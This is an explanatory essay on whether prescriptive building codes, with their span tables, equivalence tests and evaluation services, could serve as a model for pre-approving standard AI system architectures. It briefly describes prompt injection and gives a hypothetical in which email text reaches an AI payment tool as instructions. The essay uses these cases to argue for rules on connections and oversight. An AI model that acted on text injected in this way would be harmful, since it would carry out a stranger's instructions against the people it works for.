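# Prescriptive Building Codes as a Model for Certifying Standard AI Architectures

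## What would it mean to approve AI designs the way building codes approve houses?

A building code is a set of legally binding rules for the design, construction and upkeep of buildings. American codes for houses are largely prescriptive, meaning they specify what to build, down to the size and spacing of the lumber, and mostly leave out the engineering behind it. To lay a floor across a room fourteen feet wide, for example, a builder looks up a joist size and spacing in the code's span table and installs the joists. An inspector checks that the joists match the table and that nobody has cut too deeply into them to fit a pipe. Nobody recalculates the floor, because engineers have already done the calculation once for all floors of that kind.

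Under an AI version of a building code, a regulator would publish a list of standard architectures, meaning designs that experts have analysed in advance. One entry might describe an email assistant in which an AI model reads messages and drafts replies, while ordinary software holds each draft until a person presses "send". A developer would build to that entry and stay within its scope limits, the conditions of use for which the approval holds. An assessor would then compare the product with the entry and issue a certificate if they matched, without analysing the design again. This list is hypothetical, but building codes have long approved houses in this way.

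### Who writes a code and who enforces it

American rules for building houses begin with a private organisation. The International Code Council, which grew out of three regional code bodies in the 1990s, publishes fifteen model codes, as Cocke explains in *Building Codes*, an introduction from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). A model code has no legal force until a government adopts it. The model code for houses, the International Residential Code, covers one- and two-family houses and townhouses of up to three storeys. A four-storey house would fall under a different code, according to the preface to the International Code Council's *2024 International Residential Code* (2024).

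The Council revises its codes every three years. Anyone may propose a change, committees hold hearings on it, and public officials with no financial interest in the outcome cast the final votes. Industry has a large influence on which proposals reach those officials. Members of the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) sat on most of the committees for the 2027 editions, and a new rule gives the hearings more weight: a proposal that fails at both committee hearings and again at the public comment hearing never reaches the final vote. NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reports that the association had an 85% success rate on proposals that affect home building. That figure is the association's own assessment, and it lost some significant votes, including one that extended flood-resistant design to the 500-year floodplain. Someone would also have to write a list of approved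 AI designs, and the people who know most about the designs would often work for the firms that sell them.

Adoption is a separate step. Except for factory-built "manufactured" homes, the United States has no national building code that everyone must follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025). States, localities, tribes and territories choose what to adopt, usually by passing a law that cites the model code by title and edition and prints only their own changes. Every state has adopted at least one of the Council's codes in some form, the American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map* reports, but the details vary a great deal. Oklahoma moved from the 2018 residential code to the 2024 edition on 14 September 2026, skipping the 2021 edition. The Oklahoma Uniform Building Code Commission's *International Residential Code, 2024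 Edition* moves the section on automatic sprinklers for houses from the main text to an appendix, which binds only where a local government chooses to apply it.

The local building official enforces the code by issuing permits, inspecting work and ruling on departures from it. Hendersonville, Tennessee, requires owners to get a permit before constructing, enlarging, moving or demolishing a building, and the permit does not excuse violations the official missed. Builders usually submit plans for review with their application, and inspections follow at set points in the work. Topeka, Kansas, inspects framing once the roof, framing and bracing are in place and the rough plumbing and wiring have passed. Henrico County, Virginia, inspects it before insulation goes in, while the wood is still visible, and requires reinforcement of joists notched or bored beyond the allowances. The official approves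 occupancy after a final inspection, and enforcement of most provisions usually ends there, according to the online *Whole Building Design Guide*.

### A listed design is the cheap route, seldom the only one

A prescriptive building code specifies what to build, while a performance-based code states the result a building must achieve and lets the designer choose and justify the means. Cocke gives one requirement in both forms. On the first floor of a two-storey house, the prescriptive rule allows 2x4 studs to be spaced at most 16 inches apart and 2x6 studs at most 24. A performance rule might instead cap the compressive stress in the lumber at 0.9 of an allowable maximum. Someone would then have to analyse the house to determine the stress.

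The residential code joins the two. Section R301.1, which the International Code Council's *2024 IRC Code and Commentary* prints with explanations, begins with a result: a building must safely support all its loads, from its own weight to snow, wind and earthquakes. It then provides that buildings "constructed as prescribed by this code are deemed to comply". The builder who follows the tables has met the performance requirement as a matter of law, with no calculation to show for it. (European product law has a cousin of this rule, the presumption of conformity, which treats whoever follows a recognised standard as compliant until someone shows otherwise.)

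Most prescriptive building codes allow designs other than the ones they list. An AI regulator who copied the list but not this allowance would ban every design that nobody had listed yet.

A builder who wants something outside the tables can use engineered design, in which a professional justifies a particular building by calculation. If one element of an otherwise ordinary building exceeds the code's limits, the engineer has to show only that this element complies and that it works with the conventional frame around it. A builder can also ask the building official to accept a material or method that the code doesn't cover. The County of Monterey's *Request For Alternate Material, Design Or Method* describes this as a route for innovative ideas, as long as the alternative is equivalent to what the code provides. The 2024 code text that the Washington State Building Code Council (2025) reviewed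 lists strength, durability and fire safety among the points of comparison, and it calls for tests at a scale large enough to predict how the finished assembly will perform.

Cocke observes that these routes raise the price of the home, because products and methods outside the code generally need an engineer or architect, and that builders seldom take them as a result. A listing therefore reduces what the builder must spend to prove that a design is acceptable. The same arrangement for AI would let a developer build an unlisted system if the developer paid for the analysis. Whether a developer could also change one component of a listed design, and prove only that component, depends on whether the parts of an AI system can be analyzed separately as easily as the parts of a house frame.

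### Three things "architecture" can mean

So far "design" has had a loose meaning, but for AI it needs a more precise one. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. During training, software repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The model architecture is the structure of layers and connections that holds the weights. The system architecture is the arrangement of models, ordinary software, tools and permissions that makes up a working product. A product is an agent when it chooses and carries out its own series of actions with those tools, such as searching files or running code.

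A proposal to "approve the architecture" might mean approving the network's structure, the recipe for training it, or the system around the trained model, and these proposals have little in common.

Approving a network's structure would settle very little, because the structure determines some things, such as how much computation each step takes, but mostly not how the model behaves. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is noise. After training, the same layers might form a competent translator or a model that writes malicious software, depending on what the network learned. Approving a network by its layers alone would be like approving joists by their dimensions alone, whereas the span table also gives the species of wood because different species have different strengths.

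The training recipe consists of the data, the target and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Approving a recipe is more like approving a sawmill than a joist, because the regulator would have to trust the same process to keep producing the same product. The lumber trade does not trust sawmills that much, so graders sort the boards afterwards. Two runs of the same recipe can start from different random weights and produce different models, and someone has to measure how much those models differ in ways that affect safety.

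The prospects look better for the system around the model, because some properties of a system hold whatever the model's weights are. If the software around the email assistant's model gives it no way to send a message, the model cannot send one, however badly training went. The guarantee is narrow, since a careless person can still send a terrible draft, but an assessor can establish it without understanding the model. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) makes a related criticism, that work on responsible AI has concentrated on algorithms when problems can arise anywhere in a system, including in the parts that are not AI.

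### Who has made the comparison

That catalogue, which draws on literature up to July 2022, also contains a short entry titled "Building code". It proposes that an authority assess each AI system against mandatory rules before launch, and that the system not be sold until the authority approves it. Lu and colleagues credit the idea to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. As examples they cite three codes from the engineering association IEEE, for smart cities, medical-device software and power-system software. The last two belong to a line of work that the security researcher Carl Landwehr began.

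The entry describes something closer to a licensing system than a prescriptive building code. It includes a permit and an inspector but no equivalent of a span table, so it gives developers no way to rely on analysis that someone else has already done. Prescriptive house codes are cheap to apply because builders can reuse such analysis.

*A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures*, an op-ed by Broniatowski and Simons from early 2026, calls for building codes for "large social and AI systems". Experts would write technical standards, each jurisdiction would decide whether to make them compulsory, independent inspectors would check the platforms, and firms that showed compliance would gain protection from liability. This is closer to how model codes work, but the evidence behind the proposal comes from social media. In their research on Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation, for instance,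 Broniatowski and Simons found that motivated users reached such content by new paths because the platform's structure had stayed the same. The op-ed accordingly uses "architecture" in a system-level sense, to mean things like how people join groups and follow one another, but it neither lists nor analyses any AI designs.

Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, wants software engineers to answer for deadly failures as structural engineers do, but sees no practical way to apply the civil-engineering workflow to software. The parties to a skyscraper project agree on the design before construction starts, and later changes are few and small enough to check. Software teams keep changing the design as they learn what users need. This is a good objection to approving whole products in advance, but a weaker one to approving a standard architecture that fixes only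 a few features, such as which tools the model may use, and lets the developer change the rest.

No government appears to have enacted a detailed scheme of pre-approved AI designs, so the case for one depends on whether AI resembles houses in the ways that make house codes work.

### Four conditions for the comparison

An inspector can establish that a floor matches the table, but not that the table is right or that it applies to this floor. Those assurances have to come from elsewhere, and the way house codes operate suggests four conditions for them. These conditions are an inference from building practice and are not set out in any of the works cited above.

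The first is a theory or a record that predicts behaviour. Some prescriptive rules are pre-calculated provisions, which engineers derived under stated assumptions. Others are conventionally specified provisions, which rest on long good service without explicit calculation. HUD's *Residential Structural Design Guide* (2000) notes that conventional house construction owes as much to experience as to technical analysis. A good record could therefore meet this requirement without a full theory of neural networks. But light wood framing has been used since the mid-1800s, whereas AI developers replace their models so quickly that few models accumulate much of a record in any one use.

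Next, the designer has to know the loads. The residential code has a table with blanks for snow load, wind speed, earthquake category, frost depth, termites and other conditions, which the local government fills in. A listed AI design would need similar entries for what material the system will read, who can write to that material, and what the system may access or change. Someone could perhaps fill in the blanks for a program that sorts one company's invoices, but the load on a general chatbot is whatever anyone types. An AI system's load, unlike snow, can also include deliberate attacks. In prompt injection, people look for a weak point in the design and place text in material the AI reads to make it act on their instructions instead.

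Materials must also stay as they were when tested. Lumber can rot, but updating the model behind an AI product is more like replacing the lumber overnight with a different species. *The Engineer's Dilemma* (Naser, 2025) raises this problem for machine learning in construction, noting that engineering standards have relied on validated mathematical models and well-tested materials, while a learned model can change with new data and drift from its validated state. House codes offer little help with drift because their enforcement mostly ends when the occupants move in. An AI scheme would have to tie each approval to a fixed version or approve only properties that survive a change of model.

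Finally, inspection has to be easy. HUD's guide says one advantage of prescriptive rules is that a code official can inspect the work without a design professional. Anyone who looks up before the ceiling goes in can see a notched joist. An assessor can similarly read an AI product's list of permissions, though checking that the software enforces them takes more skill. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. The product is also harder to find than a house, which stays on its lot. Warden notes that a government has no way of knowing what software is running within its borders.

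## How does a code let a builder work without an engineer?

An engineer designing a floor starts with the loads, calculates how the lumber will bend under them, and then chooses a joist. A builder with a span table just looks up the joist. The two joist tables in the American residential code list the results of about a thousand of these calculations without the working. Reconstructing the calculation behind one entry shows what the builder skips and what the builder takes on trust.

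### Reading the table

The International Code Council's *Chapter 5 Floors*, from the 2015 edition of the code, has two tables of maximum spans for floor joists, where the span is the clear distance between supports. One table is for bedrooms and assumes a live load (the weight of people, furniture and anything else that comes and goes) of 30 pounds per square foot (psf). The other is for other living areas and assumes 40 psf. To look up the maximum span, the builder picks the table for the room, then a dead load (the weight of the floor itself, either 10 or 20 psf), a joist spacing, a species and grade of lumber, and a joist size.

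For a living room with a dead load of 10 psf and No. 2 spruce-pine-fir 2x10s set 16 inches apart, the printed span is 15 feet 5 inches. Spruce-pine-fir is a trade name for eight species that mills sell as one. No. 2 is a grade based on visible features such as knots and the slope of the grain. A "2x10" measures 1½ by 9¼ inches.

The joists can span 17 feet 3 inches if they are spaced 12 inches apart, but only 12 feet 7 inches at 24-inch spacing. At the original spacing, a heavier floor with a dead load of 20 psf reduces the span to 14 feet 1 inch. The same joists in a bedroom may span 17 feet 2 inches.

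### Deriving the entry

The American Wood Council's *Online Span Calculator Help* explains that the allowable span is the smallest of three results, one each for bending strength, stiffness and shear. These are the quantities for the example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fb | Allowable bending stress before adjustment | 875 pounds per square inch (psi) |
| Fb′ | Allowable bending stress after adjustment | 1,107 psi |
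| E | Modulus of elasticity, the stiffness of the wood | 1,400,000 psi |
| S | Section modulus, which measures how well the board's shape resists bending stress | 21.39 in³ |
| I | Moment of inertia, which measures how well the shape resists sagging | 98.9 in⁴ |
| w | Total load on each inch of joist | 5.556 lb |
| v | Live load on each inch of joist | 4.444 lb |
| L | Span | To be found, in inches |

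For a board of width b and depth d, S is bd²/6 and I is bd³/12. Joists spaced 16 inches apart each support a strip of floor 16 inches wide, so a total load of 50 psf puts 66.7 pounds on each foot of joist, or 5.556 pounds on each inch.

The allowable stress needs two adjustments. The 875 psi figure is for a 2x12, and shallower boards of the same grade are somewhat stronger per square inch, so a 2x10 gets a size factor of 1.1. Joists in a row also get a repetitive-member factor of 1.15, because the floor sheathing passes load from a weak board to its neighbors. The adjusted allowable stress is 875 × 1.1 × 1.15 = 1,107 psi.

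A uniform load bends a joist most at the middle of the span, where the bending moment is wL²/8. Dividing the moment by S gives the stress in the outermost wood fibers. Setting that stress equal to Fb′ and solving for the span gives:

L = √(8 × Fb′ × S ÷ w) = √(8 × 1,107 × 21.39 ÷ 5.556) ≈ 184.6 inches, or 15 feet 4.6 inches

The stiffness check concerns bouncy floors and cracked ceilings more than collapse. Under live load alone the joist may sag by at most 1/360 of its span, which is about half an inch here. The sag at the middle is 5vL⁴/(384EI), so:

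L = ∛(384 × E × I ÷ (5 × 360 × v)) ≈ 188.0 inches, or 15 feet 8 inches

Shear is far below its limit in a joist this long. Bending gives the shortest span, which to the nearest inch is the printed 15 feet 5 inches.

The American Wood Council's tables confirm that bending strength limits the span here. In *Span Tables for Joists and Rafters* (2023), a 2x10 of this stiffness, at this spacing and load, reaches 15 feet 8 inches only if its adjusted bending value is at least 1,148 psi. No. 2 spruce-pine-fir falls short, at 1,105 psi in the Council's *Design Values for Joists and Rafters* (2023), which matches the 1,107 above apart from rounding. Paying for the top grade, Select Structural, gives the builder 43% more bending strength but only seven more inches of span, because stiffness then becomes the limit.

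The allowable stress, or design value, is far below the stress that breaks a typical board. In *Bending Strength and Stiffness of No. 2 Grade Southern Pine Lumber*, França, França and colleagues (2017) broke 181 2x10 boards. The average board failed at about 5,700 psi, but the design value they derived from the same boards was about 1,030 psi. Engineers start from a stress that roughly 95% of boards can exceed, then reduce it for safety and for loads that last for years. The builder gets this margin without having to know about it.

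### What the entry assumes

The calculation is valid only under certain conditions, many of which the code states near the table. The lumber must carry the grade mark of an accredited agency. Each joist end must rest on at least 1½ inches of wood or metal, or 3 inches of masonry. A plumber may notch a joist to a sixth of its depth, about 1½ inches on a 2x10, but not in the middle third of the span. Holes may be up to a third of the joist's depth in diameter and must be at least 2 inches from the top and bottom edges.

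The Wood Council's explanation of its tables includes other assumptions. There must be at least three joists, no more than 24 inches apart, with sheathing nailed along their top edges. The 1.15 factor is not justified without those neighboring joists. Another assumption is that the load is spread evenly over the whole floor.

A bearing wall, which holds up part of the house, breaks the last assumption. When the wall runs parallel to the joists under it, the code gives no size for those joists and requires only that they be "of adequate size to support the load". Here the prescriptive rule becomes a performance rule, and somebody has to calculate the size.

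A builder also has no practical way to notice an error in the table. The 2015 bedroom table lists a span of 11 feet 1 inch for No. 3 Southern Pine 2x10s at 16 inches and the lighter dead load. This looks like a misprint, because the formula gives 12 feet 1 inch and the table lists a span of 11 feet 0 inches for the next wider spacing. The listed span happens to be safe because it is shorter than the formula allows. The underlying values also need occasional correction. The American Wood Council's *Errata to the 2018 Edition of the Design Values for Wood Construction* (2022) revises figures for Mixed Southern Pine, a related group of species.

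### Rules with no calculation behind them

Much of a house has no derivation like the one above. Osterberger, Lockyear and Brandt, in *Code-Prescribed Limitations of Conventional Construction*, an article for wood designers from 2003, sort the members of a house by what justifies them:

| Kind of provision | What justifies it | Examples from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-calculated | Engineering calculations for a stated set of assumptions | Floor-joist span tables |
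| Conventionally specified | A record of good service, with no explicit calculation | Wall studs; many of the minimum nailing rules |
| Engineered | A calculation for one application with known spans and loads | Prefabricated I-joists; metal-plate-connected trusses; sawn lumber under concentrated loads |

Studs are in the second row because the usual calculations leave out the strength a stud gains from working together with its sheathing and neighboring studs in a finished wall. Hip and valley rafters, which run along the sloping corners of a roof, are in the same row because engineers had no widely accepted way to design them. Builders had used both successfully before anyone had a good theory of how they worked.

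A record of past success doesn't show where the safe range ends. The joist calculation can be rerun for a longer span or a heavier load, but a record of satisfactory stud walls covers only walls like those already built. Osterberger and colleagues observe that houses have grown larger and more complex than those on which conventional construction built its reputation, and that it is often hard to tell when the old techniques stop being adequate. They warn that a hip or valley roof with large spans or loads may push the outside walls out of line, even though such roofs have mostly performed well.

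An AI regulator who admitted designs on their record would face the same problem. A record of trouble-free use in sorting invoices is evidence about sorting invoices. It says little about how the same design would behave with access to a bank account, and there would be no formula to rerun. (This is an inference from the building case, as are the other remarks about AI below.)

### Limits that nobody wrote down

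Some scope limits are explicit, such as the three-storey maximum. Osterberger and colleagues point out that others are set by where the entries in the tables end. In their main example, the tables stop at 26 feet because sawmills do not usually sell longer solid lumber, although no rule in the code forbids a longer joist.

The cutoff appears in the North Carolina Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Floor Joist Spans for Common Lumber Species* (2013), a set of amendments that also covers ceiling joists. For top-grade Douglas fir 2x10s under an attic without storage, the listed span is 26 feet at spacings of 12, 16, 19.2 and 24 inches. That limit comes from the lumber trade rather than from the strength of the joists, since doubling the spacing doubles the load on each joist.

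An embedded limit of this kind can disappear without any change to the code. Mills can glue short boards end to end, and the code lets builders use approved end-jointed lumber interchangeably with solid lumber of the same species and grade. A builder can therefore get a joist longer than 26 feet that meets every written rule about materials. Osterberger and colleagues hold that such a joist still needs engineering, because the code's provisions do not cover joists that long. Engineers made a comparable mistake with welded steel connections. They used them in larger sizes than anyone had tested, until the 1994 Northridge earthquake cracked them.

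People who write a list of AI designs would probably also build limits into it without noticing. An entry written when agents could work for only a few minutes might never mention duration, because its writers took that limit for granted.

### How approved parts combine badly

Every load in a house has to reach the ground. Its route, called the load path, runs from the floor to the joists, then to a wall or beam, and down through whatever stands below to the foundation. The residential code requires this path to be complete, and in an ordinary house the tables mostly ensure that it is, because each member delivers about as much load as the next is sized to carry. The living-room joist in the example above passes about 510 pounds to the wall at each end.

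A header, the beam over a window or door, gathers the load from all the joists and rafters above the opening and transfers it to a support at each end. Osterberger and colleagues found that some headers and beams in the code's tables deliver 4,000 to 8,000 pounds at each support. Many of the members below them are specified by conventional rules, which assume that loads are spread evenly along the wall.

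The range is easy to reproduce. In the North Carolina Office of the State Fire Marshal's tables, a header made of four 2x12s spans 7 feet 11 inches in a house 36 feet wide, under a roof and one floor. If the wall supports half the width of the roof and half the width of the floor, each at 50 psf, the header carries 1,800 pounds per foot and puts about 7,100 pounds on the supports at each end. The table covers this load only as far as the two short studs it requires under each end of the header. If those studs come down in the middle of a floor, they put nearly seven times as much weight on one spot as the joist in the example may carry along its entire length.

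Each of these members can comply with its own table while the house still has a weak point. Two of the article's three authors worked for a maker of engineered lumber, which gains when builders look beyond the tables, but that does not affect the arithmetic. The article proposes a modest remedy, which is for the code to identify the situations that create large point loads and specify a path for those loads down to the foundation.

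Prescriptive codes also specify how much an engineer must design when one part of a conventional house is engineered. If a manufactured header is within the ordinary limits on load and span, the engineer can design the header alone. If it exceeds either limit, the engineer must also design the load path that supports it. A component can therefore be approved on its own only if it doesn't put loads on adjacent parts that they weren't built to carry.

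Much of what passes between the parts of an AI system is text and permissions. Suppose a regulator had separately approved a tool that summarises incoming email and a tool that pays invoices on instruction from the company's own staff. Both approvals could be sound, but if a developer connected the tools, text from a stranger's email could reach the payment tool as instructions. A list of approved parts would therefore need rules about connections, and an assessor would have to trace how text and permissions move through the whole product.

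### The year the Southern Pine spans shrank

The derivation assumed a value for the strength of the wood. For Southern Pine, a group of species that supplies much of the framing lumber in the American South, that value turned out to be too high.

The values in use dated from 1991, when the industry first based them on tests of full-size boards. From 1994 the Southern Pine Inspection Bureau, which writes the grading rules, checked a sample every year. According to França and colleagues, it tested 400 No. 2 2x4s each year without breaking them. Results that reached a set trigger level would have prompted more testing, but Building Design + Construction, a trade magazine, reports that none did in 17 years of monitoring. The Bureau investigated further because the trend in the data was unfavorable and outsiders were reporting weak lumber.

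In late 2010 the Bureau got approval for a plan to break boards in the laboratory, again starting with No. 2 2x4s. The results were poor enough that it proposed immediately cutting design values by 25 to 30% for all sizes and grades. Shields's *Silver Linings*, an article in a magazine for makers of roof trusses, says the truss industry learned of the proposal in September 2011 and built a coalition against it. Nation's Building News' *Board Limits Changes to Southern Pine Design Values to 2x4s* reports that a leader of the home builders' association predicted chaos in the market and an unjustified jump in lumber prices. He asked the board that approves design values to wait until the Bureau had tested more than one size.

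The board largely agreed. In January 2012 it lowered the values for 2x4s of No. 2 grade and below, effective in June, and told the Bureau to test the rest quickly. The bending value for a No. 2 2x4 fell from 1,500 psi to 1,050.

The opponents had money at stake, but their technical complaint was sound. The testing eventually destroyed more than 7,400 full-size boards, according to the Southern Forest Products Association's *Questions & Answers New Design Values* (2013). Woodworking Network's *Comprehensive Testing of Southern Pine Lumber Completed* gives the preliminary results: design values for wider boards needed smaller reductions than the 2x4 tests had suggested, and the new 2x4 values could go up slightly. Timber Processing reports that a government laboratory then found discrepancies in the Bureau's submission, which the Bureau withdrew and resubmitted. The International Code Council's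 *ALSC Changes Southern Pine Design Values* records the final approval on 30 January 2013, with a recommended effective date of 1 June. Because this testing and review took time, builders went on using the old joist spans for more than a year after the first tests had cast doubt on them.

North Carolina printed the old and new spans side by side. These are the figures for No. 2 Southern Pine at 16 inches, with 40 psf live load and 10 psf dead load:

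| Joist | Old span | New span | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x6 | 9 ft 9 in | 9 ft 4 in | 5 in |
| 2x8 | 12 ft 10 in | 11 ft 10 in | 12 in |
| 2x10 | 16 ft 1 in | 14 ft 0 in | 25 in |
| 2x12 | 18 ft 10 in | 16 ft 6 in | 28 in |

The bending formula explains why the 2x10's span shrank. Its adjusted bending value is now 920 psi, down 24% from about 1,210 psi, a figure calculated from the old span. Because span depends on the square root of strength, it shrank by only 13%. For a 15-foot living room, the old table allowed No. 2 Southern Pine 2x10s, but the new one required 2x12s, a better grade, closer spacing or a different species.

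The Southern Forest Products Association confirms that the grading rules and the grade stamps on the lumber stayed the same. An inspector doing the job correctly, by comparing stamps with the table, would have passed the same floor every year as the wood got weaker.

The rule for ordinary wall studs did not change either. It requires a minimum grade based on historical performance, with no calculation from strength values, so the tests could not have forced a change to it. The table for studs taller than ten feet does assume a bending value and a stiffness, and its required grade went up. The unchanged rule therefore doesn't show that stud walls have strength to spare, although that is plausible because the parts of a wall reinforce one another.

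The Association says that the new values do not apply to existing houses and that the integrity of those houses has not changed. This settles their legal status, but a floor built at the old maximum span from the weaker lumber has a smaller safety margin than the table was meant to provide. Failure is still unlikely because design values are set well below breaking stress.

Corrections reached the rest of the code slowly. The joist tables had new spans by mid-2013, but the interim fix for headers was a footnote that required No. 1 Southern Pine. The American Wood Council noted that this caused trouble in Virginia because lumber suppliers do not typically carry that grade. In December 2014, the North Carolina Office of the State Fire Marshal was still warning in *Supplements to Girder and Header Span Tables for #2 Southern Pine* (2014) that the printed header spans in the state's building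 code were inadequate for the new values.

The Bureau did not study why the wood had weakened, and nobody else established the cause. França and colleagues suggest that landowners short of cash during the housing slump of 2008 to 2010 sent unusually poor trees to the mills, though they also cite earlier studies that found plantation wood weak in general. When they tested 1,223 boards from across the South some years later, the bending strength again met the old, higher values, although for the wider boards this was true only after rounding. The values of June 2013 are still the most recent, according to the Southern Forest Products Association's *Resource Design Values*. If the recovery is real and has lasted, builders are now buying more lumber than they need.

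A span table is therefore valid only while someone keeps testing the material and is willing to act on results that customers dislike. For Southern Pine, getting from the approved test plan to the new values took about two and a half years, in an industry with standard tests, a dedicated inspection bureau, a government laboratory to check its work, and a material that changes slowly. A list of AI designs that relied on assumptions about how a model behaves would need the same kind of testing for each new version of the model.

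## How do new materials and designs win approval, and what does the wait cost?

A span table doesn't cover a product invented last year. The maker of a new fastener or wall panel can propose a change to the next edition of the code and wait, or ask building officials to accept the product now as an alternative to what the code lists.

### The equivalence test

The standard rule on alternative materials and designs is in the International Building Code, the International Code Council's model code for apartment blocks, offices and most other buildings that aren't houses. The rule was section 104.11 until the 2024 edition moved it to 104.2.3. Beaton's *The evolving code evaluation process* quotes the older wording, under which the building official "shall" approve an alternative if they find it meets the intent of the code and is at least as good as what the code prescribes in areas such as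 strength, durability and fire resistance.

The applicant therefore has to prove only that a product is no worse than something already on the list, not that it is safe in an absolute sense. An official who finds it equivalent has to approve it. But that finding is the official's to make, and officials differ in how much proof they require. Duke (1988), in *Local Building Codes and the Use of Cost-Saving Methods*, a staff report to the Federal Trade Commission, observes that some inspectors accepted an engineer's stamp as proof, while others asked for so much evidence that the new method no longer saved money.

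Where no recognised test exists for a product, the official also has to approve the test procedure. Ellis (2018), in *Construction referees*, compares this to asking a referee to write the rules during the game and expecting every other referee to write the same ones. Ellis works for an anchor manufacturer and sits on the board of an organisation that sells a remedy for this problem, but the difficulty is real, because a small town's building department is unlikely to employ anyone who can design a test for a new adhesive.

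An AI regulator who borrowed the equivalence test would need something to measure. Engineers can compare two joist hangers in pounds. "At least as resistant to prompt injection as the listed email assistant" means little until people agree on how to attack both systems and how to count the failures. (The remarks about AI in this section are again inferences from the building case.)

### What an evaluation service does

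Most officials rely on an evaluation report, in which an accredited body publishes its finding that a product is equivalent to what the code prescribes. The best-known such body is the ICC Evaluation Service (ICC-ES), a non-profit subsidiary of the International Code Council. STRUCTURE magazine's *Evaluation of Innovative Building Products* describes the ICC-ES procedure, which separates deciding what to test from deciding whether a product passes.

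A manufacturer submits an application with its data. If neither the code nor an earlier decision covers that type of product, ICC-ES staff and the applicant draft acceptance criteria, which set the tests and the minimum results. A committee of building officials from around the country debates the draft at one of three public hearings a year and approves it by majority vote. Simpler criteria can go through online comment and an electronic ballot.

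The manufacturer then pays an accredited laboratory to run the tests. ICC-ES engineers review the results and calculations, and separately check how the factory controls quality. If the product passes both reviews, ICC-ES publishes a report that describes the product, how to install it and the conditions of use that limit its scope. ICC-ES now maintains hundreds of acceptance criteria, including some for ordinary products such as joist hangers and wooden I-joists.

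ICC-ES's *General Questions* describes evaluation reports as "only advisory" and leaves the final decision to the local authority. According to ICC-ES's *Who We Are*, a new report is valid for a year, after which the holder can renew it for one or two years at a time. Ellis adds that inspectors return to the factory at least annually to check that the product is still the one the laboratory tested. This system of renewal and inspection is closer to what AI would need than a building permit is, though a year would be a long time for a product whose underlying model changes every few months.

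ICC-ES's *Fee Schedule* (2025) sets fees starting at $9,950 for a new report, plus as much as $4,335 for each item that needs its own evaluation. At those rates, a four-page report covering both the building code and the residential code, for one complex product made at one American factory, would cost about $23,700. That includes the factory inspection and an extra charge for long technical reviews, but not the laboratory tests. Renewing the report for a year would cost nearly $14,000, not counting the inspector's fee. QAI Laboratories, a competitor, asks for $3,500 with a new application and prices the evaluation separately (*Code Evaluation Report Application*, 2024). A builder with an idea for a single house would find these fees much harder to afford than a company that sells a product nationally.

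ICC-ES gives no typical duration for an evaluation because the time depends heavily on the product, how prompt the applicant is, and whether anyone has to write new criteria. When a product only has to meet a standard the code already cites, ICC-ES can publish a simpler listing within eight weeks of receiving the data.

The Council thus earns money through its subsidiary from products that its codes leave out. ICC-ES has separate management and staff and competes with other accredited agencies, but it faces less competition over really new products. Intertek is a rival, yet its *Frequently Asked Questions about Code Evaluations* advises clients whose product fits no existing criteria to apply to ICC-ES for new criteria. Whoever first wrote the tests for a new kind of AI system would probably gain a similar position.

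### From alternative to ordinary product

Anchors, which fasten things to concrete and masonry, are at every stage of this process. *Concrete Anchor Design for the International Building Code*, a guide from Ellis's employer, Simpson Strong-Tie, gives helical wall ties, which are twisted metal ties, as an example of a product with no published acceptance criteria. A designer who wants to use them has to rely on tests by someone the building official accepts. Fasteners driven into concrete by gunpowder or gas are further along. ICC-ES has criteria for them, so a manufacturer can obtain a report, and a designer who relies on the report must follow its methods and stay within its limits.

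Evaluators used to treat screw anchors, heavy bolts that cut their own thread in a hole drilled into hardened concrete, as an alternative material. The 2024 building code refers designers to the American Concrete Institute's 2019 standard, ACI 318-19, and a screw anchor designed under chapter 17 of that standard now counts as an ordinary code anchor. Nobody has to show any longer that screw anchors as a type are equivalent to what the code prescribes.

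Anchors installed after the concrete is poured still need testing brand by brand. The designer has to take figures for the particular brand from the manufacturer's data or an evaluation report and put them into the standard's formulas. A brand must also pass tests in cracked concrete before anyone may use it there. Cast-in anchors, which workers set in place before the pour, have standard properties, so the designer needs only the formulas.

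An entry on an AI list would often have to work like the entry for screw anchors. The regulator could approve an arrangement once for everybody, such as one where a model drafts and a person sends. Each model used in it would still need its own test results wherever safety depended on the model's behavior.

### Tall buildings made of wood

An alternative design can be a whole type of building. Shopping malls were one until 1982, according to Colorado Code Consulting's *Assessment of Alternate Materials and Methods of Construction* (2013), a set of training slides. The most prominent recent alternative is mass timber, which consists of wood pieces that are thick enough to frame a tall building and are often made of many layers.

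Codes have long allowed heavy timber in the style of old mills, but tall wooden buildings raised an obvious worry about fire. The Council's Ad Hoc Committee on Tall Wood Buildings wrote the justifications for a set of changes, and the 2021 building code added three construction types. American Wood Council's *2024 Code Conforming Wood Design* (2025) prints their fire ratings, meaning the number of hours that each part of the building must withstand a standard fire. The most protected of the new types, IV-A, compares as follows with I-A, the most fire-resistant type of steel or concrete building:

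| Requirement | Type I-A (noncombustible) | Type IV-A (protected mass timber) |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior bearing walls | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Structural frame | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Floors | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Roofs | 1½ hours | 1½ hours |
| Reductions for certain sprinkler controls | 1 hour (½ hour for roofs) in buildings under 420 feet | None |
| Two water supplies for fire suppression | From 420 feet | From 120 feet |

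The timber building must meet the same fire ratings as a steel or concrete one, so formally this is the equivalence test again. Noncombustible material must provide two-thirds of the timber building's rating, which is two of the three hours for the frame. The wood, which chars slowly from the outside in, must provide the rest. Unlike steel and concrete buildings, timber buildings can't reduce their ratings by adding better sprinkler controls, and they need a second water supply starting at a building height 300 feet lower.

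The other two types, IV-B and IV-C, have lower ratings and let designers leave some or most of the wood exposed. The 2024 edition has already relaxed the limit for Type IV-B ceilings, which may now be fully exposed. A regulator could likewise approve an unfamiliar AI design early with tight limits on its scope, then relax them as evidence came in. But the Council revises its code every three years, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time.

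### What delay costs

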